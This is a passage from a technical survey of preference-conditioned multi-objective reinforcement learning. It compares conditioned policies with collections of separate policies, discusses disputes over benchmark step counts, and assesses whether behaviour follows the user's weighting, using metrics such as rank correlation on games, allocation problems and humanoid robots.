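| 1 (uniform) | 33% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 48% | 0.01% |

Uniform sampling almost never produces an extreme weighting when there are many objectives, as the last column shows. With five objectives, a particular weight reaches 0.95 about once in 160,000 draws. An agent trained this way has very little practice for a test like Huang and colleagues' sweep, which raises one weight to 0.95.

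But very small values of κ cause a different problem. Near a corner, some objectives have almost no weight, so the agent gains little by doing well on them. Terekhov and Gulcehre saw this on *Deep Sea Treasure*, where some of their agents produced a few poor solutions when the weight on fuel was close to zero.

The agent can also adapt the distribution of weightings as it learns. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chooses among evenly spaced weightings using an upper confidence bound, a rule that favours promising or rarely tried options. Adversarial samplers look for the weightings that the policy handles worst.

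For the delivery robot, extra practice near the switching points at 1/3 and 2/3 would improve expected utility only slightly. The network would learn exactly where to change its behaviour, but the competing policies earn nearly the same return near a switching point, so switching at 1/4 and 3/4 instead lowers expected utility by less than 1%. Practice is more valuable where the policy's return is far below the best for the weighting.

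### Reusing experience at other weightings

Agents that store their transitions can relabel them with other weightings, as in the corridor example. Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022) argue in *PD-MORL* that this helps even when the original weightings are sampled uniformly, because some weightings produce more transitions than others. A robot that saves energy moves slowly and rarely falls, so its episodes last longer. If energy-saving episodes last 1,000 steps and fast ones last 100, equal numbers of episodes give the energy-saving weightings 91% of the stored transitions. PD-MORL therefore stores each transition again with several other random weightings. It also splits the weightings into ranges and runs a parallel process to collect data for each.

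*Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds relabelling to CAPQL, on the grounds that a transition is especially informative for weightings close to the original one.

Relabelling balances the weightings but not the states. In the example, 91% of the transitions still come from slow robots, and relabelling those transitions gives the critic no additional data about high speeds.

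How much training on one weighting helps with another depends on whether their policies visit the same states. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) measures this with a conflict coefficient, Γ. The paper assumes that K basis policies approximately cover the best behaviour for every weighting. Γ is the largest chi-squared divergence, over all time steps and basis policies, between one policy's distribution over states and the average distribution of all K policies.

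If the average counts all policies equally, Γ is 0 when they all visit the same situations, and K − 1 when one of them shares no situations with the rest. For the robot, with K = 3, Γ would be close to 0 if Fast, Balanced and Frugal drove through the same corridors at slightly different speeds, and 2 if they took entirely separate routes. The paper proves that, for one exploration algorithm, learning approaches the single-objective rate when K and Γ are both small.

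#### PD-MORL's alignment term

PD-MORL also changes how the critic picks the next action for its target. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest weighted value, w · Q. PD-MORL multiplies that value by the cosine of the angle between w and Q, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as the angle grows.

Basaklar and colleagues illustrate the rule with one objective that runs from 0 to 1 and another that runs from 1 to 10. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the two available actions are worth (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The weighted values are 0.91 and 1.09, so an ordinary agent picks the second action even though the user favours the first objective. PD-MORL multiplies these values by the cosines to get 0.68 and 0.13, so it picks the first action.

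This helps a user whose weights describe the desired balance of results, but it is a mistake for one who meant the weights as an exchange rate, since the second action has the higher weighted value. The rule can also reject a clear improvement. An action worth (0.9, 10) is as good as (0.9, 1) on the first objective and far better on the second, but its score is only 0.36 because its value vector points further away from the weighting. The updates therefore don't always lead to the best weighted return, although the paper has a theorem that they do.

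PD-MORL reduces the mismatch with a second step. Before the main training run, it trains an agent at each corner weighting and at equal weights. It then fits a function that converts any weighting into the direction of the returns the agent can achieve, and uses that direction in the cosine. For the delivery robot, putting all the weight on speed would give the direction of (10, 1), because no policy earns a return on speed alone.

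PD-MORL reached a higher hypervolume than PGMORL on four of five simulated robots, by up to 25%. On the fifth, Hopper, it was 7% lower because its key solutions were poor. The agent scored 1,778 on the first objective when that objective had all the weight, but 3,533 when it had none. The solution for equal weights was worse on both objectives than either of these solutions. The alignment step therefore steered the agent towards the wrong trade-offs from the start. Basaklar and colleagues say that tuning can fix this. They also warn that PD-MORL may fail to cover the front densely when there are very many states, actions and weightings, because its updates have to be conservative.

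### When the policy ignores the weighting

Yang and colleagues observe that multi-objective agents often cover only a limited part of the front. In the extreme case, called collapse, a conditioned policy behaves the same way at every weighting.

Collapse can persist because it loses surprisingly little utility. If weightings are drawn uniformly and the delivery robot ignores them, its expected utility is its weighted return at w = 0.5. Its best option is then to always act like Balanced, which gives 7.0. A perfect response to every weighting gives 8.0, so the collapsed policy already gets seven eighths of the available utility.

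One cause is conflict between updates for different weightings. Suppose accelerating in the corridor has advantages of 0.85 on speed and −0.48 on energy saving, whatever the weighting. An episode with speed weight w = 0.8 pushes the action's probability up with a strength of 0.58, while one with w = 0.2 pushes it down with a strength of 0.21. If the network doesn't yet use the weighting, the combined push is the average, 0.185, the same as for a user with equal weights. Only the parameters that process w can learn to distinguish the two cases. D3PO's diversity term adds pressure for the policy to act differently under different weightings.

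Objectives can also conflict at a single weighting. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that managing these conflicts is crucial for keeping policies out of local optima. An agent that gets stuck in the same local optimum at every weighting will also look collapsed.

Another possible cause is that the network is too small to represent all the behaviours. To check, an engineer can train separate policies for a few very different weightings, then train the conditioned network to imitate them. If it can imitate them all, it has enough capacity for those behaviours, and the problem is in the reinforcement learning.

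Sometimes the network is right to behave the same way under different weightings. Balanced is best for all weightings between 1/3 and 2/3, and poorly chosen units can make this kind of range much wider. If the robot's designers measure energy saving in units ten times smaller, Frugal is best for every w below 5/6. A well-trained robot would then seem to ignore the weighting over most of its range, and the remedy is to rescale the rewards rather than change the network. The objectives may also not conflict. If the same driving style is best for both energy saving and gentle handling, one behaviour is correct for every weighting of the two. Policies trained separately for each weighting reveal both cases, because they also behave alike.

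*COLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses conflict between weightings. Its agent learns a shared latent space, an internal representation of knowledge that is useful for every weighting, so it doesn't have to relearn the same things for each one. Sharing alone could make interference worse, so COLA also adds a regularisation term to the critic's training to limit how much conflicting weightings distort its value estimates. COLA outperformed leading methods on a range of continuous control tasks. It can't help if the weightings all select the same corner or the objectives don't conflict, because there is then nothing to correct.

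*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* looks for shared knowledge in reward-free reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for any reward function, including every weighted sum of the objectives. The paper uses the reward-free training objective as an extra task for the multi-objective agent.

### When to expect smooth interpolation

A typical network's output changes continuously with its input, so a conditioned policy has to pass through intermediate behaviours as the weighting changes. How well those behaviours perform depends on the task.

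With a weighted sum, the delivery robot's best policy jumps from Balanced to Fast at w = 2/3. A network can only approximate the jump with a steep transition. This approximation loses little reward if the robot picks one of the two policies at random for each delivery. At w = 0.7, Fast earns 7.3 and Balanced 7.0, so an equal mixture earns 7.15.

Averaging the actions themselves can be much worse. Suppose one policy steers left around a pillar and another steers right. A network that outputs a single steering angle halfway between theirs drives into the pillar. A randomised policy that chooses again at every step can have a similar problem, because it may keep switching between left and right.

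Smooth interpolation is more plausible when good behaviour changes gradually with the weighting, as when a walking robot shortens its stride to save energy. The Hyper-MORL experiments support this. The 11,150-parameter policies learned for different trade-offs lay close to a surface in a space of only about three dimensions. But the method generates its policies from a small space, so the experiments show only that a few dimensions are enough for good results on those tasks, not that the best policies must lie in such a space.

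*GraphAllocBench* has tasks where smoothness is much less likely. Jiang and colleagues designed some of its objectives to produce fronts with gaps, separate segments and oscillations. They train with the smooth Chebyshev formula for the fronts that aren't convex. Even where Kubo and colleagues' continuity proofs rule out jumps in the target, the target can change too fast for a network to follow.

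## One conditioned policy compared with many separate ones

The main alternative to a conditioned policy is a collection of separate policies, from which the user picks the one that best suits their weighting. The delivery robot needs only three (Fast, Balanced and Frugal) if nobody wants a mixture. On harder tasks, a collection can hold 200 networks. Papers differ on which approach gives better trade-offs for the same amount of training.

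### What a fair comparison needs

The conditioned policy and the set of separate policies should get the same total number of environment steps. A step is one action by one simulated robot, whichever policy chose it and whichever processor ran it. If six parallel workers take 1.5 million steps each, the total is 9 million. The count should also include preliminary training and any test runs used to decide which policy to train next. Testing 200 policies for five episodes of 1,000 steps each takes a million steps.

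The conditioned policy and the separate policies also need equal tuning, which may lead to different settings. A learning rate that suits a network trained on every weighting may be wrong for a policy that specialises in a single weighting.

Finally, the test should measure the return a user gets at the weighting they ask for. With a collection of policies, the user gets the one with the highest estimated return, and because the estimates are noisy, the highest is likely to be too high. If ten policies are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chosen policy will look about 15 points better than it is, on average. Testing it again on new episodes removes this bias.

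Whether one conditioned policy or many separate ones does better can depend on the measure. In an experiment by Hung and colleagues with a simulated walker, PGMORL, which trains separate policies, had about twice the hypervolume of an older conditioned agent after 1.5 million steps (0.83 million against 0.42 million). But the conditioned agent's average weighted return was 317, compared with 38 for PGMORL.

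### The benchmark tasks

Most comparisons use MO-Gymnasium, an open-source library of more than 20 environments with vector rewards. Its discrete tasks include *Deep Sea Treasure*, *Minecart*, a lunar lander with four objectives, and *Fruit Tree*, where the agent walks down a binary tree to a fruit with six nutrients. Its continuous tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

| Task | Objectives |
|---|---|
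| Hopper, 2 objectives | Forward speed, jumping height |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | The same, plus low control effort |
| Ant, 2 objectives | Speed along the x-axis, speed along the y-axis |
| Ant, 3 objectives | The same, plus low control effort |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | Forward speed, low control effort |

Researchers often add a building task from another library, SustainGym. The agent heats 23 zones of a commercial building and tries to limit energy costs, temperature errors and sudden changes in power use. Scoring these separately on each of three floors gives nine objectives.

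Some of these tasks suit a shared network better than others. If the four-legged Ant could run equally fast in every direction, the best policy for a weighted sum would run in the direction of the weight vector. With weights of 0.8 on x and 0.2 on y, that is 14 degrees from the x-axis. The same gait, turned to face different directions, would work for every user. The Hopper needs more varied skills, because jumping high and moving fast require different movements.

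### How the rivals build a collection

Xu and colleagues introduced PGMORL (prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning) in 2020. It evolves a population of policies, each trained with PPO on a weighted reward. A prediction model estimates how further training under a given weighting would change each policy's returns, and the algorithm uses these estimates to decide which policies to train next and with which weights. This selection takes more computation as objectives are added. On the nine-objective building task, PGMORL exceeded the 100-hour limit for experiments in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

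That paper's own method, C-MORL, trains a few policies and then fills the gaps between them:

1. Train a small number of policies, such as six, with evenly spaced weightings. Save intermediate versions too.
2. Discard dominated policies and find the ones in the emptiest parts of the front. For each objective, the algorithm measures the gap between a policy's two neighbours as a share of the objective's range, then adds up these shares.
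3. Copy each selected policy once per objective. Train each copy to improve its objective while keeping every other return above a fraction β of its previous value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, saving new policies along the way.

Suppose the delivery robot starts from Balanced, with returns of (7, 7), and β is 0.9. Its energy return may fall to 6.3, which allows a speed return of 7.35. In the next round, the energy return may fall to 5.67, and the speed return can reach about 7.67. C-MORL can therefore store mixtures of Balanced and Fast that a weighted sum almost never selects.

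Zhao, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from the ends of the front by training one policy for each objective alone. Training then continues from each of these policies, alternating between steps that improve only the neglected objectives and minimum-norm steps that improve all objectives. The algorithm saves the undominated policies it passes through. For the robot, one track would start at Fast and move towards Balanced. The algorithm then looks for the largest remaining gaps in the front, trains a new policy aimed at each one, and tracks outwards from there.

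### D3PO and the dispute over step counts

D3PO is a conditioned PPO agent that clips each objective's loss separately. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that it had the highest hypervolume and expected utility on all eight tasks tested. D3PO trained for 5 million steps on the continuous tasks and 2 million on the discrete ones, with five seeds. The table compares its hypervolume with two sets of C-MORL results, one from the D3PO paper's rerun and one from the original C-MORL paper. The units differ from row to row.

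| Task | D3PO | C-MORL, rerun | C-MORL, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.39 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 2.20 | 1.62 | 2.29 |
| Ant, 2 objectives | 2.88 | 0.59 | 3.13 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | 3.65 | 0.99 | 4.09 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | 4.03 | 2.08 | 3.43 |
| Building, 9 objectives | 7.77 | 6.38 | 7.93 |
| *Minecart*, 3 objectives | 5.35 | 4.65 | 6.77 |
| Lunar lander, 4 objectives | 1.23 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

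D3PO beats the rerun everywhere, but C-MORL's original scores are higher than D3PO's on six of the eight tasks.

Ambadkar and colleagues give two reasons for the discrepancy. First, the C-MORL and PGMORL papers used an older version of the simulated robots. According to Zhao and colleagues, the newer version makes the tasks harder by fixing a bug that let robots keep collecting reward in an "unhealthy" state. Second, both papers allegedly undercounted their steps. C-MORL and PGMORL run six to eight parallel workers, and Ambadkar and colleagues say each worker used the full stated budget, so the true totals were six to eight times higher.

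Which method looks more efficient depends on whether the charge is right. C-MORL's stated budgets range from 500,000 steps on the discrete tasks to 2.5 million on the building task, between a quarter and half of D3PO's. If the charge is right, C-MORL actually used 3 to 4 million steps on the discrete tasks and 15 to 20 million on the building task, or 1.5 to 4 times as many as D3PO.

The C-MORL paper describes its budget as a total shared by all the policies. If so, each of six initial policies on Hopper got about 167,000 steps. Kubo and colleagues, who also reran C-MORL, changed its step counting to add up the steps of parallel workers where necessary. Their correction supports the charge that C-MORL undercounted its steps, but they don't say by how much.

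D3PO's other baselines also have a problem. The best of them on the two-objective Ant is PreCo, a conditioned method, with a hypervolume of 1.17 against D3PO's 2.88. But much of the PreCo column matches the C-MORL paper's results for a different method, GPI-LS. On four of the five robot tasks, the hypervolumes and their standard deviations are identical. On the fifth, the two-objective Ant, the standard deviation is the same, but the hypervolume is 1.17 instead of 3.10, and the expected utility is exactly half the C-MORL paper's figure.

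The Ant results for PGMORL and CAPQL, another conditioned method, also match those in the C-MORL paper to the last digit. The D3PO paper doesn't explain these matches, which are hard to reconcile with its statement that every baseline used the same number of steps as D3PO. The 1.17 figure is therefore weak evidence for D3PO's lead. The C-MORL rerun is better evidence because its scores are new and both methods use PPO, but its reliability depends on how well the D3PO team ran C-MORL's code.

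### Kubo and colleagues' comparison

Kubo and colleagues tested two of their own conditioned agents on eight discrete tasks. Both use the smooth Chebyshev formula, and the full version, CMDPI, also penalises large changes to the policy. They trained each method for 2 million steps with eight seeds, ranked the six methods on each task (1 is best), and averaged the ranks. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

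| Method | Type | Hypervolume rank | Expected utility rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | Conditioned | 1.75 ± 0.33 | 3.12 ± 0.54 |
| Simpler version (PCSAC) | Conditioned | 3.00 ± 0.72 | 3.50 ± 0.74 |
| PreCo | Conditioned | 3.75 ± 0.54 | 3.38 ± 0.57 |
| C-MORL | Separate | 4.12 ± 0.69 | 3.62 ± 0.67 |
| CAPQL | Conditioned | 4.12 ± 0.33 | 3.50 ± 0.49 |
| Weighted sum | Conditioned | 4.25 ± 0.36 | 3.88 ± 0.53 |

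CMDPI clearly leads on hypervolume, but all the intervals overlap on expected utility, which is closer to what a user receives. C-MORL ties with CAPQL on hypervolume and ranks slightly above the conditioned weighted sum, so the gap between the best and worst conditioned agents is larger than any general gap between conditioned and separate policies.

The protocol was careful. Five of the six methods ran in the same codebase, one script scored the saved returns of all six, and Kubo and colleagues tried three settings of one parameter for C-MORL and for each of their own agents. But the rerun may still understate what C-MORL can do. C-MORL got a hypervolume of zero on *Minecart* and on a navigation task called *Four Room*, which means that none of its policies beat the reference point on every objective. In its original paper, it had the best hypervolume of three methods on *Minecart*.

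CMDPI's average ranks also don't show how large some of its losses were. On the standard version of *Deep Sea Treasure*, C-MORL had about twice CMDPI's hypervolume (1,990 against 1,010) and expected utility (6.7 against 3.2). The weighted sum, CAPQL and PreCo all got the same score, with no variation between runs and no spacing between their solutions, which suggests that each had collapsed to a single behaviour. On the lunar lander, CMDPI had the lowest expected utility of all six methods, at −8.6, while CAPQL reached 12.4.

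For continuous control, Kubo and colleagues used the simpler version of their agent because the full update is hard to run stably there. Among methods that don't learn a model of the environment, this version tied with COLA on hypervolume, with an average rank of 2.00 each, and was slightly behind on expected utility, with an average rank of 2.12 against COLA's 2.00. Despite the tie, COLA had a much higher hypervolume on HalfCheetah, a running robot (8.2 against 5.0), and a much lower one on a humanoid (0.35 against 3.1). The test didn't include C-MORL or PGMORL, so it provides little evidence about separate policies.

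### How much depends on the underlying learner

When two methods of covering the front use different reinforcement learning algorithms, differences in their results may come from the algorithms. Zhao and colleagues show how large this effect can be by running front tracking with three different learners on the two-objective Ant and comparing it with PGMORL, averaging three runs of each.

| Method | Learner | Steps (millions) | Hypervolume (millions) |
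|---|---|---|---|
| Front tracking | TD7 | 19.2 | 7.14 |
| Front tracking | SAC | 22.8 | 3.75 |
| Front tracking | PPO | 24.6 | 0.43 |
| PGMORL | PPO | 85.2 | 0.68 |

TD7 is a recent actor-critic method that reuses stored experience. Replacing PPO with TD7 in the same tracking procedure raised hypervolume about 17-fold. When both methods used PPO, front tracking reached a lower hypervolume than PGMORL on this task but used less than a third of the steps. It did better than PGMORL on four of the other five tasks where the PPO methods produced usable results. The study didn't include a conditioned policy in its comparisons, so it doesn't show how one using TD7 would have performed.

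Hung and colleagues' conditioned agent, Q-Pensieve, easily beat PGMORL on most tasks, even when PGMORL had ten times as many steps. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because Q-Pensieve uses SAC and PGMORL uses PPO. The PGMORL baseline also probably wasn't learning well, since more experience should help a working method, yet its hypervolume on HalfCheetah was lower after 15 million steps than after 1.5 million.

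The comparison between Q-Pensieve and 19 separate SAC agents is more informative because both use the same basic learner. Q-Pensieve did about as well or better, even though each separate agent trained for as many steps as Q-Pensieve used in total. If the 19 agents had split that total, each would have had only about 79,000 steps. The result is strong evidence that sharing saves data, but weaker evidence about peak performance, because some of the separate agents were stuck in poor strategies and none had the stored critics that help Q-Pensieve escape them.

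The C-MORL paper reports the opposite ranking, with C-MORL reaching a higher hypervolume than both Q-Pensieve and CAPQL on all seven continuous tasks. On the two-objective Ant, it scored 3.13 against Q-Pensieve's 2.55. But if each of C-MORL's workers used the full budget, C-MORL trained on several times as much experience as the agents it beat.

Every comparison in this section comes from a paper that introduces one of the competing methods, and the new method always performs better overall. Results for the same baseline also vary widely between papers. On the two-objective humanoid, PGMORL's hypervolume is 2.62 in the C-MORL paper and 0.00 in the D3PO paper. Zhao and colleagues left out PGMORL's humanoid results because the robot kept falling over. The standard deviations in these tables, based on three to eight seeds per method, measure variation between runs of one implementation, not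 the larger differences between implementations.

### Why sharing saves data

Suppose a robot needs a million training steps to learn to walk and another 100,000 to adapt its walk to one trade-off. Training a separate policy from scratch for each of 20 trade-offs takes 22 million steps. If six policies learn from scratch and the other 14 start as copies of them, as in C-MORL, the total falls to 8 million. A conditioned policy learns to walk once and needs at most 3 million steps, as long as training on one trade-off never undoes progress on another.

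C-MORL and front tracking also share skills between policies. Their new policies start as copies of earlier ones and then train separately, while a conditioned policy keeps sharing throughout training. Copying matters because a fixed number of training steps is soon used up when every policy starts from scratch. On two-objective Hopper, C-MORL's hypervolume fell from 1.39 to 1.32 when the number of initial policies rose from six to 11 with the same total steps. Keeping six initial policies and doubling the steps raised it to 1.45.

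A shared network also takes less storage. For the two-objective Ant, D3PO has 23,314 parameters, while the C-MORL collection has about 3.8 million. The saving hardly matters at this scale, since the whole collection fits in 15 megabytes. But 200 copies of a 4-billion-parameter language model would take 1.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision.

### Why sharing can cost peak performance

A user with one fixed weighting gets only part of the benefit of a conditioned policy's training, because most episodes use other weightings. Those episodes help while the network is learning skills that every user needs, but later they can shift the shared parameters away from values that suit this user. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that sharing parameters doesn't guarantee an improvement for every weighting.

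Separate policies also make it easier to keep good results. C-MORL saves intermediate policies, so later training can't erase a good one. A conditioned network has to perform well at every weighting at once. Suppose one saved version of the delivery robot's network earns a weighted return of 8.2 at w = 0.8 and 7.6 at w = 0.2, and a later version earns 7.9 at w = 0.8 and 8.2 at w = 0.2. A collection could keep the better policy for each user and give both of them 8.2. An operator with one conditioned network has to choose a version, and either choice leaves one user worse off. Keeping both versions would solve the problem, but the operator would then be storing a small collection.

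These losses come from training, and a large enough network could in principle match every specialist. An operator who has settled on a weighting can measure the loss by copying the conditioned network and training the copy at that weighting alone. If the return barely changes, sharing probably lowered it very little. If the return rises a lot, either training on the other weightings held the network back or it needed more training, and the copy is the better policy for the operator either way.

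## Whether behaviour follows the weighting

A conditioned policy can do well in comparisons like these while ignoring its weighting. The collapsed delivery robot always acts like Balanced, yet it gets 49 of the possible 55 on hypervolume and seven eighths of the possible expected utility.

Such a robot lacks what De las Heras Molins and colleagues call "controllability", the degree to which changing the weighting changes behaviour in the intended direction.

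### What the usual measures miss

The version of expected utility that takes the best solution in the set for each weighting suits a collection of separate policies, but it can overstate how well a conditioned policy performs, because that policy may not run the best behaviour it has learned. Suppose a robot has learned all three behaviours but has them backwards, with Fast below w = 1/3 and Frugal above w = 2/3. For a user with w = 0.9, the measure uses Fast's weighted return of 9.1, but the robot runs Frugal and gets 1.9.

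The table compares four robots, with averages over weightings drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The "barely responsive" robot acts like Balanced on at least 99% of deliveries. On the rest, it acts like Frugal at low w and like Fast at high w, so its speed return rises only slightly with w, from 6.94 to 7.03.

| Robot | Hypervolume | Expected utility, best in set | Expected utility, as earned | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation, speed |
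|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Always Balanced | 49 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.88 | undefined |
| Backwards | 55 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.53 | −0.94 |
| Barely responsive | 49.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The backwards robot gets full marks on hypervolume and on the first version of expected utility. It scores lower on the second version, but the robot that ignores its input still gets 7 out of 8 on that version.

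The last two columns are attempts to measure controllability directly. Cosine similarity applies the cosine from PD-MORL's alignment term to the weighting w and the return vector J:

cosine similarity = (w · J) / (‖w‖ ‖J‖)

The score equals 1 when the returns are in the same proportions as the weights. Maximising a weighted sum doesn't guarantee those proportions, so the correct robot scores slightly below 1. When no weight or return is negative, the score can't fall below 0, and even the backwards robot gets a positive score.

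Spearman's rank correlation looks at one objective at a time. The evaluator runs the policy at many weightings, ranks the runs by the weight on that objective, ranks them again by the return on it, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = cov(weight ranks, return ranks) / (σ of weight ranks × σ of return ranks)

A value of 1 means that a higher weight always came with a higher return, −1 means that it always came with a lower one, and values near 0 mean the two orders are unrelated. For example, at speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correct robot's speed returns are 1, 1, 7, 10 and 10. Tied returns share their average rank, so the return ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, and ρ is 0.95. If every return is the same, ρ is undefined.

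Rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so the barely responsive robot scores a perfect 1.00, higher than the correct one. Rank correlation therefore needs a second number, such as the range of returns or the responsiveness slope that Huang and colleagues measured on walking humanoids.

### Three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether the usual measures can distinguish a conditioned agent from agents that don't receive a weighting. They used three games with three objectives each: *Tetris*, a version of *Snake* with 256 snakes in one world, and a battle arena game (MOBA) in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They compared MOPPO, the conditioned agent, with ordinary PPO using a single reward and with MOPPO without the weighting as an input.

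The researchers trained 30 agents of each kind per game, for 150 million to 3 billion steps. They kept the best run from each set of 30, judged by game performance and by return at equal weights. They then ran the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weightings. The table's middle columns give PPO's score first and the conditioned agent's second.

| Game | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity | Conditioned agent's rank correlations |
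|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 1.33 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.69 | 0.79 / 0.85 | experience 0.74, survival 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| *Snake* | 1.17 / 1.02 | 1.99 / 1.97 | 0.78 / 0.78 | survival 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| *Tetris* | 0.13 / 0.43 | 5.68 / 5.82 | 0.65 / 0.72 | clearing several lines 0.87, fast drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

PPO can't respond to a weighting, yet it had the higher hypervolume and expected utility in two of the three games. The agents tied on cosine similarity in *Snake*, and the conditioned agent scored only modestly higher in the other two games. Sparsity, a measure of how far apart neighbouring solutions lie, distinguished the agents in every game. Researchers usually count low sparsity as good, but the conditioned agent had the highest sparsity because its solutions were the most spread out.

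PPO reached a hypervolume of about 1.33 in the battle arena. This is the largest possible value, since the study scaled each return to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). PPO therefore came close to the best observed result on all three objectives at once. This makes sense because the stronger team in this game dies less, gains more experience and destroys more towers. When objectives conflict this little, one strong policy dominates a spread of weaker ones, and hypervolume mostly measures skill.

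The rank correlations differ far more between objectives within a game than the usual measures show. In *Snake*, the user has almost perfect control over how carefully the snake avoids dying and no significant control over food. Raising the weight on eating other snakes' corpses tends to make the snake eat fewer of them. The average correlation over the three objectives would be about 0.05, which would hide these differences.

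The study doesn't report how much the correlations vary between training runs. Its selection rule favoured agents that play well, which may not be the ones that follow the weighting most closely.

### When the policy is at fault, and when the task is

Even an optimal policy can have a low correlation, because badly chosen units can make one behaviour right for most weightings. If the delivery robot's energy saving is measured in units ten times smaller, a robot that makes the best choice at every weighting has a rank correlation of only 0.65 for speed. If the objectives don't conflict, the correlation reflects only noise.

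The reward for destroying towers in the battle arena may be badly scaled. Destroying a tower gives a reward of 4.53, dying gives −1, and each unit of experience gives 0.00169, so even a small weight on towers may make the agent pursue them as hard as it can. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that some returns level off once the weight passes a certain value.

Negative correlations can be clearer evidence of a fault, depending on how the test varies the weights. If it raises one weight and keeps the others in fixed proportion, the best policy's return on that objective never falls as the weight rises. Suppose policy A is best at a low weight on speed, and policy B is slower. If B is no better than A on the remaining objectives, A beats it at every weighting. If B is better on them, that advantage counts for less as the weight on speed rises, so B still can't beat A. A clear fall in return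 therefore points to poor training, provided that the rest of the environment stays the same.

Unlike such a sweep, the *Snake* test spread 30 weightings over all possible combinations, so a high weight on corpses usually came with low weights on food and survival. Suppose the number of corpses a snake eats depends only on how long it lives, which depends only on the weight on survival. The weight on corpses would then have no effect, but its rank correlation with the corpse return would still be about −0.47 for uniformly drawn weightings, because the weights must sum to one. The observed correlation of −0.66 isn't far from that.

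The reward sizes make this explanation plausible. The reward is 0.01 for a corpse, 0.1 for a piece of food and −1 for a collision. With weights of 0.8 on corpses and 0.1 on each of the others, a corpse adds 0.008 to the weighted reward, less than the 0.01 a piece of food adds. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also suspect the reward design. Multiplying the corpse reward by ten and training again would test the explanation.

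### Nineteen allocation problems

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, *GraphAllocBench*, lets researchers choose how difficult the objectives are. An agent runs a simplified city with limited resources, such as water and labour, and a list of demands, such as food banks. At each step it adds or removes one unit of production for one demand, or does nothing. The objectives are formulas based on the amounts produced, so the designers can give them thresholds, spikes and oscillations. The 19 problems have two to five objectives each, and the three largest have 100 demands and 100 resources.

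Their ordering score is also based on rank correlation. To compute it, they sweep the weight on each objective from 0 to 1, fill in the other weights at random, and check whether the returns are in increasing order. They rescale the correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation and 0.75 means a correlation of 0.5. Because the score compares the returns with a sorted copy of themselves, plateaus don't lower it, and the correct delivery robot would score 1.

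Jiang and colleagues compared their own PPO agent with Pareto set learning, PD-MORL and envelope Q-learning on the 16 smaller problems, with five seeds each. Pareto set learning had the highest hypervolume on ten of them, but its ordering scores were no better overall than PPO's. The two measures disagreed most sharply on a problem with randomly generated objectives, labelled 5c:

| Agent | Share of ideal hypervolume | Ordering score | Equivalent ρ |
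|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto set learning | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| PPO | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| PD-MORL | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 0.41 | 0.49 | −0.02 |

The first three agents cover nearly the same share of the front, but only PPO's weights work as reliable controls.

On the largest problems, switching from a plain network to the graph neural network mentioned earlier reduced control. In the most extreme case, hypervolume rose from 7.9 million to 33.7 million while the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.54, which is close to no correlation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the plain network may find solutions that are worse overall but better aligned with the weights.

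Thresholds caused a different kind of failure. In one problem, an objective gives no reward until production passes a certain level. The right response is to pass that level or put no resources into the objective, but the PPO agent often stopped partway and wasted the resources. Networks tend to respond smoothly, which is wrong for this task.

The number of objectives alone did less harm. With 20 simple objectives that each rise with one product, the ordering score was still 0.89.

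### Walking robots

Tests on robots can measure behaviour in joules and metres, which makes it easier to see whether a change in weighting matters. *PCHC* trains the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on two tasks. The robot trades resistance to pushes against long strides when walking, and against low energy use when getting up from the floor.

Training uses PPO, with the separate critics described earlier. The actor contains five expert networks, spaced evenly between the two objectives. A formula based on the Beta distribution turns the user's weighting into a blend of the experts, so the network doesn't have to learn how to blend them. The user doesn't control the rewards for basic skills and natural movement.

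*PCHC* ran 1,000 simulated robots at each of five weightings.

| Weight on resisting pushes | Energy when getting up and standing (J) | Still standing after strong pushes | Stride (m) | Drift from path when walking (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 463 | 62% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 481 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 518 | 76% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 583 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 666 | 97% | 0.42 | 0.23 |
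| Fixed baseline | 550 | 69% | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Every column moves in the intended direction at every step, so all the rank correlations have an absolute value of 1. However, more than half of the total reduction in drift occurs in the first quarter of the weight range, while energy use rises most in the last quarter.

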